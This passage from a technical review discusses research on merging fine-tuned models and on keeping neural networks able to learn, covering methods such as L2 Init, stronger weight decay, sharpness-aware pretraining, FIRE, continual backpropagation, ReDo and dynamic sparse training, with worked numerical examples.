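These results show that the signs of a good merge depend on the merging method. They don't show how much the outcome depends on the particular pair, because it could still be the sum of each model's own tendency to merge well or badly. Suppose merging models A and C keeps 95% of their specialist performance, A and D 90%, and B and C 85%. If individual tendencies add up, merging B and D should keep 80%, so a result of 93% would mean that the pairing matters. Applying this check to all 190 pairs would show how much of the variation can't be explained by individual tendencies.

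The two groups may also disagree because they studied different situations. In a merge of 51 adapters, each partner contributes little and unusual matches average out, but in a merge of two models, the result depends heavily on the only partner. Rahamim and colleagues' results also depended somewhat on the merging method. The link between mergeability and the base model's knowledge disappeared when they merged Qwen2.5-3B adapters by plain averaging.

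Their finding suggests giving more weight to adapters for tasks that the base model does badly. In a small trial with four tasks, this preserved more of the gains from fine-tuning on the two tasks where the base model was weak, with little or no loss on the two where it was strong.

### Do merged skills work together?

A merged model might keep its knowledge of Portuguese and contract law but still fail on questions about contracts written in Portuguese. Cao et al., Rahamim et al. and Zhou et al. all test each skill on its own task, so their results do not show whether merged skills combine. Song and Zheng report that merged models have topped public leaderboards, but a model can raise its average over several tests without solving any problem that needs two skills at once.

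A model that has two skills may still fail to combine them. In the letter-puzzle experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models trained on two operations almost never got an unfamiliar combination of them entirely right. Those models were not merged, so the result doesn't predict how merged models would perform, but it is a reason to test them on unfamiliar combinations.

Such a test needs problems that require both skills and appear in none of the training data. Suppose the merged model interprets 80% of Portuguese clauses correctly and answers 70% of legal questions correctly in English. If the two kinds of errors are independent, it should answer about 56% of legal questions correctly in Portuguese. A score of 20% would mean that merging had preserved the skills separately but the model could not use them together.

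The developer should also run the specialist models on the same test, because the law model may retain some ability in Portuguese from pretraining. If the law model scores 50%, merging has added only 6 points. Comparing the merged model with one fine-tuned on both datasets at once would show how much performance the developer loses by merging instead of retraining.

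## What keeps a network able to learn, and does rewiring it help?

Several methods keep small networks learning through hundreds or thousands of tasks. Some pull the weights back towards their starting values, and others replace units that contribute little. None of these methods requires rewiring, and it is unclear whether rewiring helps beyond the fresh weights it introduces. In language models of up to 4 billion parameters, changes to pretraining have improved later fine-tuning or reduced forgetting.

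### Pulling weights back to where they started

A freshly initialised network learns well, so one remedy is to keep the weights close to their initial values. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

training loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the initial parameters and λ sets the strength of the pull. They call the method L2 Init. Ordinary L2 regularisation has the same form with zero in place of θ₀. If the current task has no use for a weight, the weight's gradient is close to zero and the penalty returns it to its initial value.

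This penalty can revive the frozen ReLU unit described earlier, which had a weight of 2, a bias of −10 and pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1 as inputs. If the weight and bias started at 0.5 and 0.1, then once the penalty has closed 95% of the distance back to those values, the weight is 0.575 and the bias −0.405, so the unit responds to any brightness above about 0.7. But with plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, each step closes only 0.02% of the remaining distance, so the unit takes about 13,000 steps to respond to even the brightest pixel.

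Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy compared methods on five series of image tasks. L2 Init matched or beat continual backpropagation, the unit-replacement method described below, on four of them. Ordinary L2 regularisation prevented the loss of plasticity on only two. It also left the networks with a lower feature rank, perhaps because it pulls every weight matrix towards zero, while the initial matrices have full rank.

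One variant pulled the weights towards a new random target at every step instead of towards θ₀, and it worked much worse. Since the random targets average zero, this variant amounts to ordinary L2 regularisation with added noise. The result suggests that L2 Init works because its target is fixed over time and differs between weights, not because it is random. The experiments used small networks, with fully connected layers of 100 units. They did not measure forgetting, though pulling a weight towards θ₀ to free it for a new task may also erase what it did for an old one.

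### Stronger weight decay in pretraining

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, that fraction is the learning rate times a setting λ. A common default for λ is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 17,000 steps to halve with this default, and about 1,700 with λ = 1.0.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained groups of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models that differed within each group only in λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, reading comprehension and refusing harmful requests. The table compares the λ that gave the lowest loss after pretraining with the λ that gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

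| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ by pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two values coincide for the largest model, but the researchers tried only three settings there (0, 0.1 and 1.0).

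In the last row, a developer who chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have picked the one that did worst after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss was 2.609 with the default weight decay (λ = 0.1), 2.621 with λ = 0.3 and 2.706 with λ = 1.0, but both models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning recipe does not seem to explain this. Han, Bordt and colleagues fine-tuned 216 more copies of the smaller-budget OLMo-2 models on two of the datasets, using different learning rates, batch sizes and decay settings, and stronger decay in pretraining still helped.

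The researchers measured plasticity by the final score. A higher score benefits a developer whether the model had a head start or learned faster, but it doesn't show which happened. A head start may be part of the explanation, because simple classifiers trained on the frozen models' internal representations were generally more accurate when decay had been stronger.

The method also has drawbacks. In the OLMo-2 model with the longer training, average accuracy on five general tests was 0.61 at λ = 0.1, 0.60 at 0.3 and 0.56 at 1.0, although the paper concludes that stronger decay does not seem to affect the base models' general ability. Models that learned more in fine-tuning also sometimes lost more of their old abilities. The best λ fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when training was seven times longer. The OLMo-1B model in the overtraining experiments was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, far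 beyond the range tested here, so strong decay may not help such a model.

### Keeping the loss surface flat

If sharpness makes a model forget during fine-tuning, developers could try to reduce it during pretraining. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does so by calculating each gradient at a slightly worse point nearby:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

The expression in brackets is the current weights moved a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Suppose two minima both have zero loss, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. At a distance of 0.1, the loss is 0.5 around the first and 0.005 around the second. The two minima are equally good under the ordinary training objective, but SAM favours the flatter one. SAM needs a second gradient calculation at every step.

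*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) forgot less for a given amount learned in fine-tuning, although they were not always better before fine-tuning. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final period of learning-rate decay had a similar effect. In OLMo2-1B, a short phase of SAM between the main pretraining and fine-tuning reduced both forgetting and the damage from 4-bit quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight as one of 16 values.

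These experiments partly fill a gap in Rofin and colleagues' argument, because the experimenters varied the learning-rate schedule themselves and forgetting changed. The improvement is mainly in stability. The paper leaves open whether lower sharpness also helps with reinforcement learning or adapters.

### Changing all the weights at once

Developers can also wait until new data arrives and then change the weights in one operation. A full reset restores the network's ability to learn but discards everything it had learned. A milder method, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks all the weights and adds noise, but developers have to guess how much shrinking and noise to use.

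Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace the guess with a calculation. For each weight matrix W, they look for the nearest matrix W̃ that satisfies a condition typical of good initial weights:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I.

Under this condition, the layer passes on every independent direction of its input with equal strength. The solution keeps the directions of W and sets all its singular values to 1. Under simplifying assumptions, Han, Park and colleagues prove that approaching this condition tightens limits on the curvature of the loss, on how far the feature rank can fall, and on how unevenly activity is spread over the units.

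An exact solution takes a lot of computation for large matrices, so FIRE approximates it. It divides W by its overall size, then repeatedly replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Values of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.94 and 0.79 after one round and about 1.00 and 0.94 after two. FIRE works well with only about five rounds, but these can enlarge a small value at most 7.6 times. In a layer with 512 equal singular values, each would grow only from 0.044 to 0.33. Five rounds therefore make a few strong directions less dominant but leave most values in a wide layer well below 1. This suggests that the benefit does not depend on meeting the condition exactly.

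To test FIRE on language, Han, Park and colleagues pretrained a GPT model with 0.1 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, then trained it on a mixture of those articles and general web text. They ran the second stage separately from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and from two later ones. FIRE gave better results than continuing to train the unmodified model, even from the latest checkpoint, and beat a carefully tuned version of Shrink and Perturb.

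A fully reset model performed worse than one that continued training, even though the continued model had already lost some plasticity. The gap narrowed for later checkpoints, but only because the continued model got worse. For this model, the knowledge lost in a reset outweighed the plasticity regained.

That conclusion probably holds even more strongly for large models, which have learned more that could be lost, but FIRE is untested on them. The tiny model had also trained past its best point on a small dataset, whereas large language models usually see most of their data only once. All these experiments kept the old data in the training mixture, so they do not show whether FIRE protects old abilities when a developer fine-tunes on new data alone.

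### Replacing one unit at a time

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues proposed against the loss of plasticity they had demonstrated, resets only the units that contribute least. It keeps a running score, called utility, for every hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's current output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. After each ordinary step of gradient descent, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

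1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates each unit's utility.
2. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies this number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It draws new random incoming weights for that unit, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and sets its age and utility to zero.

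Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, adding it does not change the network's output. Its utility also starts at zero, so without a minimum age for replacement, the algorithm would replace it before it had learned anything.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so about one unit was replaced every 200 steps. Over the experiment's roughly one million steps, that adds up to some 5,000 replacements, or about ten per unit.

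Continual backpropagation did best of all the methods tested on the long series of ImageNet tasks. On CIFAR-100, it performed at least as well as networks trained from scratch, left almost no dead units, and reached 76.1% accuracy on the full set of categories. The walking robot trained with this method kept improving through all 50 million steps on constant friction, whereas its performance had collapsed under the standard algorithm. The robot experiments also used a slight L2 penalty, because without it performance depended heavily on the exact settings.

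Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their results do not quite support this, since ordinary L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, also kept the ImageNet network learning.

### Why do unit resets sometimes fail?

ReDo (recycling dormant neurons) is a simpler method that periodically resets units whose average activity is low compared with the rest of their layer. It can choose different units than continual backpropagation does. Suppose unit A outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1, while unit B outputs 3 and has two outgoing weights of 0.01. Multiplying each unit's output by the sum of its weights' absolute values gives a contribution of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for A and 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 for B, so continual backpropagation would replace B first. ReDo ignores the outgoing weights, so it would rank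 A as closer to dormant.

The evidence on ReDo is mixed. It performed roughly as well as L2 Init in experiments by Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, but Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, found it much weaker on the two image benchmarks of Dohare and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, most units still became inactive, and accuracy was lower than with no treatment.

On the ImageNet tasks, ReDo removed nearly all the silent units, but many units then responded to almost every input. A ReLU unit that is always on passes its total input through unchanged, so it is linear and adds little to what the network can compute. Robine and colleagues measure this by how much a unit's on–off state reveals about the input. A unit that is on half the time provides 1 bit of information, while one that is on 1% or 99% of the time provides only 0.08 bits. Counting silent units misses those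 that are almost always on.

Their own method adjusts each unit's threshold to keep the share of inputs that activate it within a target range. They report that the method matched or outperformed the reset-based methods on both benchmarks.

Even continual backpropagation did poorly in the image experiments by Han, Park and colleagues. To explain this, they point to earlier work in which methods that preserve trainability improved generalisation only slightly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dohare and colleagues also measured accuracy on unseen images. The network type may also matter, since Dohare and colleagues used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, while Han, Park and colleagues used a small vision transformer for the same images.

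### Removing connections and growing new ones

Unlike the methods so far, dynamic sparse training rewires the network during training, keeping only a small share of the possible connections at any time. Sparse evolutionary training (SET), introduced in 2018, removes the connections with weights closest to zero after each pass through the data and adds the same number at random positions. RigL, introduced in 2020, adds connections where the gradient is largest and starts them at a weight of zero. The method of Zhang and colleagues, described at the beginning, uses the pattern of the remaining connections to choose where to add new ones.

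Suppose a network has connections with weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.02. Removing the last one barely changes the output. Now suppose three missing connections would have gradients of 0.1, −0.8 and 0.3. RigL adds the one with −0.8, and the next step of plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves its weight from 0 to 0.08. SET would be equally likely to add any of the three.

The choice of rule matters for frozen units. A dead ReLU unit has zero slope and zero output, so every missing connection into or out of it has zero gradient. RigL selects new connections by gradient size, which gives no basis for adding any of these. SET adds connections at random, so it might revive the unit if a new incoming weight pushes the unit's total input above zero.

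Neuroplastic Expansion, a 2025 method for reinforcement learning, combines growth with pruning. The network starts small and gains connections where gradients are large, while the algorithm removes dormant units and revisits earlier experience to protect what the network has learned. The network keeps growing while it learns its task, rather than being enlarged after training, so it always has some recently added weights.

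Extra parameters alone are not enough to keep a network able to learn. Han, Park and colleagues also tested plasticity injection, which adds new parameters partway through reinforcement learning. It performed poorly on Atari games and in controlling a simulated humanoid robot.

### New wiring or just fresh weights?

When SET replaces a connection, it changes both the connection's position and its weight, so an improvement could come from either. Comparing four versions of the same sparse network would separate the two effects, if each version changed the same number of connections at the same times. The table shows invented accuracies on late tasks.

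| Version | Wiring | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | Old | Old | 60% |
| Reset weak weights in place | Old | Fresh | 72% |
| Move weak connections but keep their weights | New | Old | 61% |
| Full dynamic sparse training | New | Fresh | 73% |

With these scores, fresh weights would account for nearly all of the gain. If resetting in place gave only 62%, the gain would depend on having both fresh weights and new wiring. All four versions should treat the optimiser's running averages the same way, because clearing them can affect learning. A fifth version could start training with the final wiring from the last row and keep it fixed. If it did equally well, the wiring would matter more than the process of rewiring.

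The fresh-weights explanation fits some methods better than others. Continual backpropagation can replace large, useless incoming weights with small random ones. RigL removes weights that are already near zero and starts the new ones at exactly zero, so resetting the removed weights to zero without moving the connections would change almost nothing. If RigL preserves plasticity in some setting, the new positions of the connections are the more likely reason.

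L2 Init, continual backpropagation and threshold control all preserved plasticity in networks with fixed wiring, so rewiring is not necessary, at least in small image networks. These results do not show whether rewiring could help further. The difference between fixed wiring and rewiring is also smaller than it seems, because continual backpropagation in effect cuts a unit's outgoing connections when it sets their weights to zero, and training then grows them back.

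### Which parts of a fixed network adapt best?

Some parts of a network may adapt better than others without any reset or rewiring. Liu, Shavit and Kong (2026), in *Characterizing plastic regions in neural networks*, looked for such parts in image classifiers. They define a plastic region as a continuous stretch of the network where some manipulation gives a better trade-off between a new domain and the old one than it does in other stretches of equal size. Equal size matters because changing more weights usually gives a network more room to adapt.

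They report finding a plastic region in ResNet-18. It worked for several new domains, its benefit accumulated as the network adapted to one domain after another, and manipulating it restored some ability to adapt in checkpoints that had become rigid. They then examined nine architectures and described properties that seem to help or hinder plastic regions from forming. The ResNet-18 results therefore should not be generalized to all networks, let alone to language models.

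Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components*, compared types of component instead of regions. They define a component's plasticity as its average rate of change:

P(f) = average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖,

taken over pairs of inputs x and y. A component that doubles every difference between inputs scores 2, and one that always gives the same output scores 0. Like the definition by Abel and colleagues, this does not measure learning, so it is useful here only if it predicts how well the component adapts.

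In an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, the attention modules had the highest rate of change, followed by the first feedforward layer, the second feedforward layer and the normalisation layers. Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned one type of component at a time and kept the others frozen. The table lists the types from highest to lowest rate of change, with average accuracy in per cent.

| Component trained | SGD, 11 datasets | Adam, 4 datasets | 1,000 images each, 4 datasets |
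|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 90.8 | 82.2 | 94.4 |
| First feedforward layer | 90.7 | 81.4 | 93.8 |
| Second feedforward layer | 90.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
| Normalisation before feedforward | 89.9 | 79.4 | 93.4 |
| Normalisation before attention | 89.8 | 79.2 | 93.0 |

The components with higher rates of change generally did better, and their results varied less with the learning rate. But differences in size could also explain this. One type of normalisation layer has about 28,000 trainable parameters in this experiment, while the attention modules have about 28 million. The top three rows have similar numbers of weights, so comparing them is fairer. They differ by at most about a point, and the order of the two feedforward layers reverses under Adam.

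Odonnat and colleagues reply that parameter count alone does not determine performance. Training only normalisation layers reached 89.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.1% reported elsewhere for LoRA with about 15 times as many parameters. This supports their reply, but it doesn't show that the rate of change explains the rest. A more direct test would vary one component's rate of change while keeping its parameter count fixed, and fine-tune each version.

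Their advice to favour non-smooth components does not contradict the advice to pretrain for low sharpness. Sharpness concerns changes in the weights, and reducing it lessened forgetting, whereas Odonnat and colleagues studied the rate of change in response to the inputs and measured only performance on the new task.

### Can the shape of a network predict its plasticity?

Topological data analysis offers measures that might detect a loss of plasticity before it harms performance. Its main tool, persistent homology, describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale. For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and any two are joined if they are no more than a distance r apart. At r = 1 the points form two clumps, which merge only at r = 9. The two clumps persist over a long range of scales, so they are probably a real feature of the data. A clump that appeared at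 1 and merged at 1.1 could be due to chance. The same method detects rings. A ring appears when the points around a hole join up, and it disappears when the hole fills in.

Neural persistence, which Rieck and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to the weights of a layer. It scales the weights so that the largest is 1, then starts with all the units separate and adds connections from strongest to weakest. It records 1 minus a connection's strength only when that connection joins two separate groups. Neural persistence is the square root of the sum of the squares of these values.

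Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and connections of strength 1, 0.9 and 0.2 successively join the groups. The records are then 0, 0.1 and 0.8, and neural persistence is about 0.81. If the third connection has a strength of 0.9, the records are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and neural persistence falls to about 0.14. A high value therefore means that some parts of the layer are joined to the rest only by weak connections. Rieck and colleagues used the measure to decide when to stop training without a separate validation set.

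In 2020, Naitzat and colleagues studied the data instead of the weights. They trained networks to separate two categories whose points formed intertwined shapes, and counted the clumps and holes in each category after every layer. The shapes became simpler from layer to layer, until each category was close to a single clump. The shapes simplified faster with ReLU units than with tanh units, because a ReLU can send many different inputs to the same output.

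Such simplification could make later adaptation harder. If a network trained to separate cats from dogs maps all dogs to one tight cluster, it has to recover distinctions that its last layers have discarded when a new task requires telling breeds apart. This resembles the argument by Joudaki and colleagues that compression leads to redundant units. But earlier layers may still distinguish the breeds, in which case fine-tuning could restore the lost distinctions quickly.

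Neither study tested whether its measure predicts how well a network adapts. A particular weakness of neural persistence is that it stays the same when every weight is doubled, although the scale of the weights can strongly affect further training. To show that topological measures are useful, researchers would have to calculate them for a series of checkpoints, run the same probe task on each, and check whether the measures predict the results better than simpler quantities such as weight size, feature rank or the length of training.
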